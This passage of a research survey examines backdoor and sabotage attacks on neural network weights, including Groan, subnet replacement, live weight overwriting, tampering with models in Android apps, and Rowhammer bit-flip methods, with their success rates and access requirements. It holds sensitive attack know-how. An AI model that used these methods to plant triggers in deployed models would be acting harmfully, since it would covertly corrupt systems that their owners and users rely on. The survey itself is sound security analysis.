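On simulated images of the same kind, the altered VGG-16 assigned 85.81 per cent to the target class, while its clean accuracy fell from 73.36 to 67.17 per cent. The attack also succeeded on 21 of 28 real photographs (75 per cent) of the printed trigger. These covered seven scenes, including a T-shirt, a keyboard, a microwave oven and a view through a beer glass. The model correctly labelled all nine photographs without a trigger.

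This makes a printed trigger plausible, which is more than the few-flip attacks have shown. An earlier short paper by Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2021), *Subnet Replacement*, had shown a printed trigger activating a detector but gave no success rate. With only 28 photographs, the true rate could easily lie anywhere between about 57 and 87 per cent, and several photographs of one scene are weaker evidence than the same number of separate scenes would be. Nine clean photographs are too few to estimate reliably how often the detector would respond by accident in daily use. The researchers also did not measure how success changes with distance, or test a moving camera, bad weather or road signs. They tested the photographs only on a VGG-16, one of the widest architectures in the study, so the demonstration does not show how well the attack would work on a compact model.

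### When part of the model is public

Many developers take a large public encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and train only a small private decoder, which turns the features into an answer. An attacker can then know most of the architecture and many of the weights, but nothing about the decoder. *Tossing in the Dark* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) describes Groan, an attack for this situation.

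Their grey-box attacker knows more about the model's weights than Qi and colleagues' attacker, but less about its design. The attacker has every weight of the encoder, but doesn't know the decoder's weights or design. The attacker can send images to the victim's service and sees only the predicted label, without confidence scores. Groan changes the model with memory faults, so the attacker also runs a program on the same machine and shares the encoder's file in memory with the victim.

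To replace the missing decoder, the attacker trains a substitute on labels from the victim model. On CIFAR-10 this takes 3,000 queries. The attacker first trains the substitute on the victim's labels for 1,000 randomly selected images, then gets labels for 1,000 images that the substitute classifies with the least confidence and trains it again. Finally, the attacker computes a provisional trigger and queries the victim with 1,000 triggered images that lie close to the border of the target class. The ImageNet attacks follow the same procedure with 15,000 queries.

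The attacker then attaches the substitute to the real encoder and looks for encoder bits to flip. The search alternates between improving the trigger while the bits stay fixed and choosing another bit while the trigger stays fixed. To choose a bit, it tries to reduce

$$L\big(\tilde{f}(A(x)),\, t\big) + \alpha\, L\big(\tilde{f}(x),\, y\big)$$

where $\tilde{f}$ is the encoder with its flipped bits followed by the substitute decoder, $A(x)$ is the triggered image, $t$ is the target class and $y$ is the correct label. $L$ is a loss that falls as the model becomes more confident in the label given. The search considers only bits that the attacker's memory chips can flip in the right direction, and at most one per page.

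The weight $\alpha$ on clean accuracy matters more here than in attacks on the final layer, because a change in the encoder passes through every later layer and can easily damage ordinary answers. Wang and colleagues adjust $\alpha$ after each flip according to current attack success and accuracy. When they fixed $\alpha$ at 1, attack success never passed 2.23 per cent. The search stalled after one or two flips because further changes would have taken clean accuracy below their minimum.

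Wang and colleagues tested 8-bit models on real DDR4 memory. The accuracy and success columns are percentages.

| Images and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success | Bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 87.70 | 86.74 | 89.27 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 88.14 | 83.50 | 93.13 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 88.35 | 84.51 | 91.44 | 14 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.03 | 72.53 | 84.67 | 27 |
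| ImageNet, ViT-B | 78.89 | 76.63 | 89.37 | 85 |
| ImageNet, ViT-H | 79.93 | 76.04 | 91.60 | 136 |

These results are good for an attacker who can't see the decoder, but worse than those of white-box attacks on both measures. Five of the six models lost more than 2 points of accuracy. The largest model needed the most flips, but the number of flips grew more slowly than model size. ViT-H has about seven times as many weights as ViT-B and needed 1.6 times as many flips.

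The choice of queries made a large difference. With 3,000 random queries, attack success on the substitute was over 91 per cent for all three CIFAR-10 models, but on the victims it fell to between 54 and 67 per cent, and VGG-11's clean accuracy dropped to 60.68 per cent. An attacker who tested only on the substitute would have greatly overestimated how well the backdoor worked.

Groan only partly answers the question of whether an attacker can do without the weights, because it flips bits only in the encoder, which the attacker has read in full. For VGG-16, Wang and colleagues treat the 13 convolution layers as the encoder and the last three layers as the decoder, so the attacker doesn't know most of the weights. But the attack works because the part the attacker changes is public. If a company also fine-tunes its encoder and keeps the result private, the attacker no longer has the values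 the search depends on.

### Would one payload work on many victims?

Qi and colleagues argue that subnet replacement scales because malware could carry a detector, trained once, as a fixed set of numbers and use it to infect every model of the same architecture, "regardless their intended tasks". Groan, by contrast, requires new queries, a new substitute and a new choice of bits for each new decoder.

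The claim has reasonable support for standard architectures. The same procedure worked on 40 separately trained CIFAR-10 models, at least as measured by attack success. But an attacker can download the weights of an unmodified public model, so the method is most useful against a standard architecture with private weights, such as a public model that a company has fine-tuned on its own data.

*Subnet Replacement* comes closest to testing that case. Ten face-recognition models shared one set of published convolution layers, and the researchers retrained only the last layers of each. The attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time and reduced clean accuracy by less than 1 per cent. All ten models distinguished between ten people, so the experiment doesn't cover models with different tasks. If a payload raises the score of class 7, that class might be "stop sign" in one model, "speed limit"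 in another, and absent from a model with five classes. Developers also rescale pixel values in different ways before an image enters the network, which would change what the detector receives. The payload might still work in many fine-tuned models, but these tests don't show that it would work "regardless of task".

Custom architectures are a harder obstacle. If a developer widens one layer or adds another, the detector has the wrong shape and its weights belong at different positions. An attacker who learns the new architecture can train a new detector for it, but then loses the convenience of a single payload. Standard designs can also have restrictions. In a residual network, where a shortcut carries channels past some layers, the attacker must use matching channels on the shortcut and the main route.

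Converting a model for deployment causes similar problems, even when its original design stays the same. Developers often compress a model to 8-bit integers or compile it into a program for a particular processor. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, explain that one common format merges each normalisation step, which rescales a layer's outputs, into the convolution before it. The attacker would have to merge the detector's weights in the same way. A layer's 8-bit weights also share a scale factor, which usually depends on the victim's largest weights, so the integer 75 could represent 0.75 in one model and 0.3 in another. The attacker would have to read this factor or replace it, and replacing it would alter the rest of the layer. Qi and colleagues' experiments don't cover converted models.

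Attackers who only want to break a model need to know only its architecture, even after conversion. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) flipped bits in the code of compiled models, where the compiler stores the network's structure. Programs with the same structure but different weights shared many vulnerable bits, and an average of 1.4 flips reduced accuracy to random guessing. Abumandour and colleagues target the few numbers that a quantised model keeps at high precision. Fine-tuning doesn't change the locations of these numbers, and when the faults were ideally placed, at least 81.5 per cent of runs on each of ten models ended at chance accuracy. Of the ten earlier bit-flip attacks they compared, the only two that needed none of the weights also worked by corrupting code.

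These attacks show that an attacker can tell from a converted model's structure where damage will be severe. However, they only sabotage the model, which is much easier than planting a backdoor. Almost any large error in the right place ruins a classifier, while a backdoor has to change the model's response to one trigger without affecting its ordinary answers.

Narrow models are the last difficulty, and they cause the most trouble for the malware scenario. Such malware would target personal devices, where compact networks such as MobileNet-V2 are most useful. On ImageNet, MobileNet-V2 lost at least 7.78 points of accuracy in all ten detector placements, and about 30 points or more in three of them. A fixed payload can't check in advance which placement a particular phone's model will tolerate, so malware that spread widely would visibly damage some of its victims' models.

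## What access does the attacker need?

Subnet replacement spares the attacker from reading the victim's weights, but not from writing to them. Every attack described so far produces a list of changes to stored numbers, and the attacker has to get those changes into the copy of the model that the victim uses. There are five main routes:

| Route | Access the attacker needs first | Knowledge of the model | How long the change lasts | Who gets the altered model |
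|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the model before download | Control of a publishing account, a developer's build system or the download connection | Complete, since the attacker has the file | Until users install a clean version | Everyone who downloads the altered copy |
| Writing to the stored file | Permission to write to that file | At least the architecture, and usually the weights, because write permission tends to come with read permission | Until someone replaces the file | One machine, or every machine that loads from shared storage |
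| Interfering as the model loads | Code running on the machine, able to alter the software that loads the model | At least the architecture | As long as the interfering code stays in place | Programs on that machine |
| Writing to a running process | Usually administrator rights | Architecture and weights | Until the program loads a clean copy | Everyone who uses that running copy |
| Causing memory faults | An ordinary program on the same physical machine, which must have vulnerable memory | Architecture and weights, at least for the part that changes | Until a clean copy replaces the altered one in memory | Everyone who uses that copy |

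On the first four routes, the attacker already has write access somewhere, gained through theft, deception or a job at the company. With memory faults, the attacker's program instead uses a hardware defect to change the victim's memory, which it has no permission to access. That explains much of the research interest in this route, even though the faults are hard to control.

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) lists other ways to gain access, including malicious software in the core of the operating system, compromised firmware, and plug-in devices that can write to memory directly. These mostly give the attacker the same power as the fourth route. An attacker with this access needs little else to sabotage a model, though a backdoor takes more preparation. In the paper's own attack, flipping two sign bits cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet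 by 99.8 per cent, and choosing the bits took no real images and at most one test run on random input.

The attacker also has to get the trigger into the model's input. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on phone models, distinguishes control of the input from the ability to change the model, and lists backdoors as needing both. Controlling the input is easy when the model uses a camera on a public road, since anyone can put up a sticker, but it might take another intrusion when the model reads only a company's internal records.

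### Altering the file or intercepting it

Qi and colleagues describe three ways to deliver subnet replacement to an ordinary computer, and they ran their tests only in a laboratory. The simplest way is to overwrite part of the model's file. PyTorch, the widely used software they tested, loads the altered file without verifying it. Qi and colleagues consider this method the easiest to detect, because comparing the file with the original reveals the change. They say practitioners seldom make that comparison, but they don't measure how often it happens.

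When a program asks the operating system to open its model file, their second method intercepts the request and returns an altered model. The researchers did this on both Windows and Linux. The file on disk is unchanged, so a check of it would find nothing wrong.

The attacker still has to change some software to set up the interception. In the Windows version, the program loads a substitute for one of the system's software libraries, and in another variant the attacker edits Python's files. The attack therefore leaves evidence in the software around the model instead of in the model's file, so an owner who checks software for tampering but ignores model files would be more likely to catch it than a plain edit to the weights.

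In both cases, the attacker's code is already running on the victim's machine before the backdoor step begins, and it can change either the model or the software that loads it. Qi and colleagues suggest bundling the attack with something people install willingly, such as a free video downloader. In their third, "remote" method, the attacker first exploits an unrelated flaw over a network to run commands on the machine, then continues as before. They say a known bug in one of Nvidia's image-processing libraries might work, but they present this step as a possibility and give no success rate.

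These demonstrations show that an attacker who controls the machine can deliver the altered model, which is not very surprising.

### Changing a model while it runs

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attack on models in running programs. The attacker uses administrator rights to find the weights in the program's memory and overwrite some of them. The program keeps running, and the model's file stays the same. The researchers built Windows and Linux versions of the attack for TensorFlow, another common software package for neural networks.

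This attacker has to know the weights in advance. Costales and colleagues expect the attacker to get them from another copy of the same product, for example by extracting the model from a car's firmware or a desktop program. If the vendor then updates the model, the attacker may have to compute a new set of changes.

The attacker computes the changes elsewhere by retraining the model on a mixture of clean and triggered examples, updating only the weights with the largest gradients. Costales and colleagues wanted to change few weights because network monitoring might detect a whole new model being sent to the victim's machine.

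Their CIFAR-10 classifier had about 45.9 million weights. Changing 1,000 of them, or 0.002 per cent, made a four-pixel trigger succeed 92.79 per cent of the time and reduced accuracy on clean inputs from 95.01 to 92.15 per cent. The new values take up 4 kilobytes, while the whole model takes up 183.5 megabytes.

The attacker needed little of the training data. In a version that changed up to 1,000 weights in every layer, the attack still succeeded on 93.48 per cent of triggered CIFAR-10 images when the attacker had 1 per cent of the data, although accuracy on clean images fell to 91.34 per cent.

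The researchers also altered a model that predicts a car's steering angle from pictures of the road. They counted the attack as successful if the model's prediction on a triggered image was within 30 degrees of the chosen right turn, which happened more than 99 per cent of the time. The unaltered model's predictions were already that close on a third of triggered images, so the figure overstates the attack's effect.

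### Why would an intruder bother?

An attacker with administrator rights can read the user's files, record passwords, replace the classifier with another program, or change its output. Planting a hidden flaw in sign recognition seems an odd use of those rights. Security engineers often ask whether a weakness crosses a security boundary, meaning it lets attackers do something they couldn't do before. Overwriting weights doesn't obviously cross one if the attacker already has administrator rights.

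Costales and colleagues reply that an attack is easier to hide in weights than in code, because an analyst who finds malicious code can eventually work out what it does, but nobody has a reliable way to infer an attacker's purpose from altered weights. They also argue that badly written attack code can crash a program, while changing weights can't.

The first argument is partly right. The victim might never learn what the trigger was or which past decisions it affected, which would be a problem for an investigation. But the victim can remove the altered weights without understanding them, by restoring a clean copy. The second argument leaves out the code that finds and overwrites the weights. That code can crash, or antivirus software can catch it, like any other malware.

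A backdoor is also selective. For a burglar, a security camera that ignores only one person is more useful than a broken one, because nobody comes to repair it. But a replacement program could be just as selective, so this is an argument for backdoors in general more than for putting them in weights.

Changing the weights makes more sense when the change can outlast the intrusion. Suppose a company finds malware on a server, removes it, changes the passwords and reinstalls the software, but then restores the model from a shared folder where the attacker had also altered it. The backdoor returns with the model, and the attacker now only needs to present the trigger. A change in running memory would probably not survive the clean-up.

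Some evidence also suggests that backdoored models escape notice. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) put backdoored models into 54 Android apps and submitted the apps to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. None of the engines reported a problem. The researchers had expected this, because most engines look for malicious code and the attack left the apps' code unchanged. However, the test did not cover any malware that an attacker might need to alter a model on someone else's phone.

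The objection holds when the attacker has lasting control of the machine that runs the model and wants something the machine itself can supply, such as data or money. It is much weaker when the attacker's access is brief or narrow. Someone who can write to the folder where a company stores its models may be unable to run code on the servers that load them. Someone who steals a publishing account controls a file but not the computers that download it. In such cases, altering the weights lets attackers influence machines they never controlled. Attackers who induce memory faults have a similar reason to target weights, because they lack permission to change the victim's program in the usual way.

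By this test, the demonstrations by Qi and colleagues and by Costales and colleagues are among the weaker cases for a weight backdoor, because both begin with the attacker's code on the victim's machine. Tampering with a model before the victim downloads it is a stronger case, although it takes less technical ingenuity.

### Malicious code and malicious weights

A "malicious model" may have harmful code in its file rather than a backdoor in its weights. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle format, which PyTorch has traditionally used to save models, can carry code that runs when a program opens the file. An attacker can use this code to take over the computer without changing the model's answers or needing a trigger.

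*MalModel* (2024) describes an attack that hides the bytes of a malicious program among the parameters of a phone app's model and uses a backdoor to control when the program runs. The weights serve mainly as storage, and the hidden program causes the damage.

*DeepPayload* describes a different kind of backdoor, which changes the network's structure and leaves the original weights as they were. Li, Hua and colleagues trained a small trigger detector and attached it to the victim model as an extra branch, along with arithmetic that switches the output when the detector fires. An inspector could in principle spot the extra branch by comparing the structure with a standard design. Subnet replacement also inserts a detector, but it does this by overwriting existing weights, so the structure looks normal.

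A backdoor that exists only in a model's weights contains no executable code and does harm only through the model's answers. A scanner that looks for malicious code would therefore miss it, and counting the model files with malicious code on a public repository would not show how many have backdoored weights.

Research on model repositories has mostly shown what an attacker could do. Abbasi and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers backdoor a pre-trained encoder, and the classifiers that other people build on it inherit the backdoor. An attacker could publish such an encoder under their own name or tamper with someone else's. Researchers have also edited language models in ways that would suit an attack through a repository. These experiments support the claim that a tampered download could spread a backdoor, but they don't measure how many tampered models are in circulation.

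### What studies of phone apps found

Phone apps provide better evidence about real products because anyone can download and inspect them. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese app markets and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41 per cent) stored their models without encryption.

Encryption often failed to keep the others secret, because an app has to decrypt its model before using it. The researchers ran protected apps on their own device and copied the decrypted models from memory. They recovered 18 different models, which a total of 347 apps used. Because apps share models, an attacker could compute changes for one model and use the same changes on dozens of apps.

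However, Sun and colleagues studied theft, and reading a model on one's own phone is very different from altering it on someone else's. Their results show that attackers can often get white-box knowledge of app models easily, but not that they can easily get write access.

Later papers sometimes overstate these findings. *THEMIS* (2025), which proposes a way to watermark phone models, states that most models in apps are unprotected. It cites two earlier studies, but one of them, by Sun and colleagues, found that most apps encrypted their models. The Android market may also have changed since 2020.

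*DeepPayload* comes closer to testing whether apps accept an altered model. Li, Hua and colleagues collected 116 Android apps that contained a model, replaced each model with a backdoored version, and rebuilt the apps. Of the rebuilt apps, 54 (47 per cent) ran without crashing, including a payment app with more than 100 million downloads and a traffic-sign detector with more than 1,000.

Security measures caused only 34 of the 62 failures. Those apps resisted rebuilding, for example by checking at start-up that they still had the developer's digital signature. The other 28 failed because the researchers' tool couldn't handle the model's format, inputs or number type, and a more capable tool might have succeeded. Up to 71 per cent of the apps could therefore be open to this attack.

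All of these were copies on the researchers' own equipment, though, and a real attacker would have to persuade people to install a rebuilt app. Anyone who could do that could also change the app's code, so the objection from prior compromise applies. Li, Hua and colleagues mention two ways to avoid rebuilding the app. Some apps download their model after installation, and an attacker might intercept the transfer. Others keep the model in storage that another app on the phone can write to. The researchers didn't count how many apps are exposed to either attack.

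More recent work has improved the attack without making access easier. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) took 89 models from a collection of 38,387 apps and reports an average attack success rate 12.5 per cent higher than *DeepPayload*'s. The models come from real products, but the researchers could freely change the ones they had extracted, so the study didn't test how an attacker would get write access. Huang and colleagues conclude that many attacks on phone models depend on strong assumptions about deployment.

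Models that belong to the phone's operating system are harder to alter. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante et al., 2026) examines the models that Apple ships with its devices. Many are stored on a part of the disk that is read-only while the device runs, and the device verifies a seal on it at start-up. According to the paper, an attacker with the highest software privileges on a standard iPhone can read these models but can't change them.

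They got past the seal by using a jailbroken device, meaning one without the manufacturer's restrictions. The device was virtual rather than a physical phone. Changing 16 bytes in one file, the size of four 32-bit weights, altered a prediction model's answer on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. They observed no further check on the weights when the device used the model.

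The experiment shows that the seal is an important protection and that little else protects the models if it is bypassed. It did not demonstrate a backdoor, since the answers changed without any trigger, and eight inputs are a very small test. Models that Apple delivers as separate downloads are stored outside the sealed area, so they may be easier to reach. Eleven of the models in the study are designed to be updated on the device, so a changed weight in one of them isn't by itself a sign of tampering. Agyemang and colleagues did not report the weight change to Apple as a vulnerability. They class it as a robustness result, which fits the view that an attacker with this much control has already compromised the device.

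### From opportunity to incident

In all of these experiments, researchers altered their own copies of the models. The studies measure the opportunity to alter weights, and they can't establish whether or how often criminals do it. A survey that looks for unencrypted models wouldn't detect tampering.

To confirm a real attack, an investigator would need a trusted copy of the original model and an input pattern that reliably produces the wrong answer in the altered model but not in the original. Finding a changed file wouldn't be enough, because developers legitimately change weights whenever they retrain, fine-tune or compress a model. If the attacker changed the weights only in memory, the evidence might be gone before anyone investigated. A low number of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that attacks are rare, though the difficulty of detecting attacks isn't evidence that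 they are happening.

### How the setting changes the problem

On a **phone**, the attacker can usually study the model by installing the same app. Changing it on other people's phones is harder, because the operating system normally keeps apps out of each other's private files. Breaking into phones one at a time also affects few users for the effort involved. Tampering with the model before the developer ships it would reach every user with the next update, but the attacker would first have to compromise the developer.

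**Edge devices**, such as smart cameras and the computers in cars, suit a backdoor better in some respects. The attacker can buy an identical unit and take their time extracting the model, as Costales and colleagues propose. Some devices are in public places where a stranger may be able to reach the hardware, and anyone who walks past a camera can show it a trigger. The attacker might also care more about making the model fail selectively than about the data on the device. Whether the attacker can write to the model depends heavily on how the manufacturer controls updates, which varies between products.

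A **company server** is more likely to run a private or fine-tuned model, so the attacker may not have the weights in advance. The attacker would most plausibly get in through an employee with access to the model or a stolen password for the storage system. Either could make an exploit unnecessary, and if several servers load the same stored file, one edit affects them all. Memory faults are less promising here because an outsider can't run the attacking program on the servers if the company runs only its own software on them.

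With a **hosted model service**, customers send inputs over the internet and have no direct access to the weights. An attacker can easily supply the trigger by becoming a customer, but write access is probably harder to get than in the other three settings. The provider controls the model files and which programs share a machine, so it can keep customers' code off the machines that run its models. An insider or an intruder in the provider's storage would face fewer barriers, and one altered copy could answer requests from many customers.

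## How reliably can memory faults make the change?

An attacker without permission to write to a model can still try to change it through Rowhammer. Computer memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks, so the machine refreshes it, typically every 64 milliseconds. When a program repeatedly accesses the same rows, cells in neighboring rows leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge before the next refresh, its bit flips. The attacker's program only needs permission to use its own rows, and the neighboring rows can belong to someone else.

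Researchers first described the effect in 2014. Makers of DDR4, still a common type of memory, responded with target row refresh, a circuit that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. *Retrospective* (2023) reports that later work by Rowhammer's discoverers found ways around such protections in every chip they tested. Attackers can therefore flip bits in much of today's memory. To add a backdoor, they must also flip the right bits and leave most of the others unchanged.

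### What has to line up

The machine must have a vulnerable memory module with a weak cell at the right position within a page. That cell must flip in the right direction, because a given cell usually flips only from 0 to 1 or only from 1 to 0. The operating system must also put the right page of weights over that cell, which attackers arrange by exploiting the predictable way it reuses freed memory. Finally, the hammering must cause few harmful flips in other cells.

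To find weak cells, the attacker first hammers memory that their own program holds and records which bits flip. They have to do this separately for each module. *FP-Rowhammer* (2023) tested 36 modules of the same model and found that each two-megabyte stretch of memory had a unique set of flips. Repeating the hammering didn't always flip the same bits. Roy and colleagues found that with longer hammering, the number of flips settled to a stable value over ten repetitions in the row they tested on each of three modules.

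Mapping can be slow. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* reports 94 minutes for 128 megabytes, and at that rate 1 gigabyte would take about 12.5 hours. The attacker has to do the mapping on the victim's machine, and the map is useless if the service moves to another machine.

### The odds of finding the right cell

One gibibyte (GiB) of memory, a little over a billion bytes, holds 262,144 pages of 32,768 bits. Suppose that each cell is weak with probability $p$, independently of all the others, and that the attacker has mapped $m$ pages. The chance that at least one page has weak cells at all of $r$ chosen positions is

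$$P = 1 - (1 - p^r)^m \approx m\,p^r$$

where the approximation holds if the result is small. For a single bit and 0.01 flippable bits per million, this gives 0.0026, the figure that Abumandour and colleagues report in the paper on their sabotage attack, CoarseHammer. They also cite measurements on 40 DDR4 modules with Blacksmith, a tool that searches for effective ways to hammer. Those modules ranged from 0.11 to 2,065 flips per million bits, with a median of 33. The table applies the formula to 1 GiB of mapped memory.

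| Flippable bits per million | Expected pages that match one chosen bit | Chance of at least one such page | Expected pages that match two chosen bits | Flippable bits on an average page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0003 |
| 0.11 (least vulnerable module) | 0.029 | 0.028 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.004 |
| 33 (median module) | 8.7 | 0.9998 | 0.0003 | 1.1 |
| 2,065 (most vulnerable module) | 541 | almost 1 | 1.1 | 68 |

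On the median module, an attacker can almost certainly find a place in memory to flip one chosen bit, but almost never one to flip two chosen bits in the same page. If the two bits are in different pages, the attacker can search for each match separately, and so will find both more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Flipping two target bits in one page is plausible on the most vulnerable memory module, but that page would have about 68 flippable bits. If the weights are 32-bit numbers, about two of those 68 would be the highest exponent bit of a weight, and flipping one such bit can ruin the model. The attacker needs enough weak cells to hit the target, but not so many that unwanted flips damage the rest of the page.

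The assumption of independence doesn't quite hold in real memory, where weak cells evidently cluster. On Roy and colleagues' least vulnerable module, only 7.1 per cent of pages had any weak cell. If weak cells were independent, fewer than one page in the whole GiB should have had four or more. Yet one of their attacks on that module used 16 pages averaging more than four flips each. Some pages therefore offer better multi-bit matches than the formula predicts, and many offer none.

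The odds may be lower still, because each chosen bit has to flip in a particular direction. *Don't Knock* found about as many cells that flip from 0 to 1 as from 1 to 0, so the attacker should halve any rate that counts both kinds. Halving would cut the expected matches from 8.7 to about 4.3, and the odds for two bits from 0.0003 to 0.00007. However, the median of 33 may already include most of this reduction, because it comes from memory filled with random data, where about half of the weak cells would hold a value that can't flip.

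*Don't Knock* makes a similar calculation for 128 megabytes and gets a probability of almost 1 for one bit, 0.03 for two bits in a page and 0.00003 for three. These figures are too high because they assume 34 weak cells per page, the count for one example page, while the average across that memory was about 12. Using the average lowers the probability for two bits to about 0.004, before allowing for the direction of the flips.

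An attacker is much more likely to succeed if any of many different bits would work. OneFlip had 789 candidate weights in its CIFAR-10 model, each with one usable bit. At 0.01 flippable bits per million, an attacker who could use any of them would find a match about 87 per cent of the time. Some candidates fail OneFlip's later checks, however, and if only a tenth passed, the chance would be about 19 per cent. Memory with few weak cells also causes few collateral flips, which helps explain why OneFlip worked well on the least faulty of Roy and colleagues' modules and badly on the others.

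### One flip per page

*Don't Knock* builds the limit of one flip per page into the search for a backdoor. The method divides the model's weights into groups that cover different pages and picks the weight with the largest gradient in each group. It then adjusts those weights and the trigger together. At intervals, it reduces each weight's change to a single bit flip, keeping only the most significant bit that differs. For example, if the search changes a weight from 1101 to 1010 in binary, three bits differ, and flipping only the most significant of them gives 1001. The loss jumps after each reduction, and further adjustment brings it down again.

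The researchers tested the method on 8-bit models and compared the bits it needed to flip with the cells they could flip in DDR4 memory. All figures except the number of flips are percentages.

| Images and model | Bit flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 10 | 91.78 | 89.04 | 92.67 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 95 | 92.62 | 89.56 | 89.58 |
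| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99 | 93.10 | 90.71 | 93.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 1,463 | 73.31 | 68.59 | 71.42 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,475 | 76.13 | 68.94 | 96.20 |

This is far better than Targeted Bit Trojan's result on the same memory, where only one of its bits could flip. (The paper's list of contributions gives 94 per cent success and 91 per cent accuracy for the physical attack on ResNet-20, but those figures are for the model edited in software.) The ImageNet models still need many flips. On the median module in the earlier table, any one of the 1,475 bits for ResNet-50 would almost certainly have a match, but the chance that all of them do is only about 77 per cent.

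The number of collateral flips depends heavily on the memory module. Across 20 chips, *Don't Knock* lists averages from about 1 to 109 flips per page. On the DDR4 memory used for the attack, gentler hammering reduced the extra flips to about four per target page. The researchers found that these had little effect, because a flip can change an 8-bit weight by only a limited amount.

Roy and colleagues got worse results when they ran the *Don't Knock* method on their three modules. With an 8-bit ResNet-20, it succeeded on 83.1 to 87.0 per cent of triggered images, and clean accuracy averaged 80.4 per cent, about ten points below the unmodified model. With VGG-16, it kept accuracy at 91.8 per cent but succeeded only about 63 per cent of the time. They were testing a rival to their own method, so they may not have got the best results from it.

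### Swapping blocks of weights

*Deep-TROJ* flips bits in the page table, the operating system's record of where each page is in memory, rather than in the weights. This makes the model read a different block of its own weights in place of the correct one. The method picks a few blocks with large gradients and works out what weights the attacker would want in them. It then searches the model for the most similar blocks to use as replacements, while optimising the trigger to work with them.

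The researchers assumed that the page-table flips would work and do not report testing the attack on physical memory. Under that assumption, across fifteen 8-bit models, the attack changed at most five addresses. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 92.19 to 99.65 per cent of the time and lowered accuracy by at most 0.14 points. On ImageNet, it succeeded at least 99.52 per cent of the time and lowered accuracy by at most 0.63 points.

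There are good reasons to doubt that the results would carry over. *Deep-TROJ* swaps blocks of 128 weights, but an ordinary 4-kilobyte page holds 4,096 weights in 8-bit form, so redirecting a page would replace 32 times as many weights as in the experiments. Changing one address to another may also take several bit flips. Two random 16-bit addresses differ in eight bits on average, and all of them are in the same page-table entry, which is the hardest case in the placement calculation. The paper nevertheless compares its five "iterations" with ProFlip's 12 individual bit flips.

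An attacker who could control page tables this precisely could instead gain higher privileges and overwrite the model directly. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) explains that corrupting a page table can give an ordinary program such privileges.

### Fitting the backdoor to the faults

Roy and colleagues' attack, ROBBIN, starts from the memory instead of the model. They map every flip that hammering causes on a module, then look for places where those flips would help to create a backdoor. For each page $p$ of the model and each vulnerable page $d$ of memory, they compute a score:

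$$r_{p,d} = \sum_b V_{d,b}\, s_{p,b}$$

Here $V_{d,b}$ is 1 if hammering can flip bit $b$ from the value the model stores there, and 0 otherwise. $s_{p,b}$ estimates how strongly that flip would affect the backdoor, based on the weight's gradient and the bit's importance within the weight.

The score depends on the size of the gradient but not its sign, so it doesn't show whether a flip would help or hurt. Roy and colleagues therefore take the 20 best-scoring memory pages for each page of weights and test each one on a copy of the model, including all its collateral flips. They keep the page that raises attack success most without pushing clean accuracy below a limit. For a model that occupies 265 pages, this takes at most 5,300 tests, while trying every vulnerable page would take almost five million even on the least faulty module.

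ROBBIN was tested on an Intel desktop with three DDR4 modules, from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Hammering flipped bits in 7.1, 36.7 and 60.9 per cent of their pages respectively. On all three modules, ROBBIN reached close to 90 per cent success with accuracy above 83 per cent, for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 in both 8-bit and 32-bit form. OneFlip's performance varied much more across the same modules.

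This consistency comes with a loss of clean accuracy. ResNet-20 lost about five points in both the 8-bit and 32-bit formats. VGG-16 lost only about two points in 8-bit but up to eight in 32-bit. Much of the attack's success on ResNet-20 comes from the trigger alone.

Accounting for collateral flips seems essential. Roy and colleagues tried a version that ignored them, one that ignored which cells the hardware could flip, and one that assigned pages at random. None got above 50 per cent success without sacrificing clean accuracy, and the trigger alone had roughly that success rate on the 32-bit ResNet-20.

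ROBBIN also shows why the number of flips is a poor measure of difficulty on real hardware. For an 8-bit ResNet-20, it used 70 to 86 flips, several times as many as ProFlip, but they fell on only 13 to 16 pages. The attacker didn't have to place each flip separately, because all the flips on a page happen together once that page of weights is in position.

The method also worked on a larger network, an 8-bit ResNet-50, with 84.4 per cent success on CIFAR-10 and 97.7 per cent on ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3.6 and 3.9 points respectively. The ImageNet model started at 88.8 per cent accuracy, well above the roughly 76 per cent that *Don't Knock* and *Deep-TROJ* give for the same architecture, so Roy and colleagues may be using a more lenient measure.

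### Breaking a model takes less precision

CoarseHammer makes a useful contrast, because its attacker only wants to ruin the model and accepts a flip in any bit of its high-precision numbers. If there are $L$ such bits spread over $C$ pages, the chance of hitting at least one is

$$P_{\text{any}} = 1 - (1-p)^{mL/C}$$

For memory with 0.01 flippable bits per million, Abumandour and colleagues get a probability between 0.948 and 1.000 of being able to flip an acceptable bit in each of six networks. The 0.948 figure corresponds to about 1,100 acceptable bits on each page. If the attack needs one exact bit, the probability on the same memory is 0.0026. One white-box sabotage attack needed an average of 28 exact bits for a ResNet-20, and the probability of being able to flip that many is about 2 in 10¹¹³.

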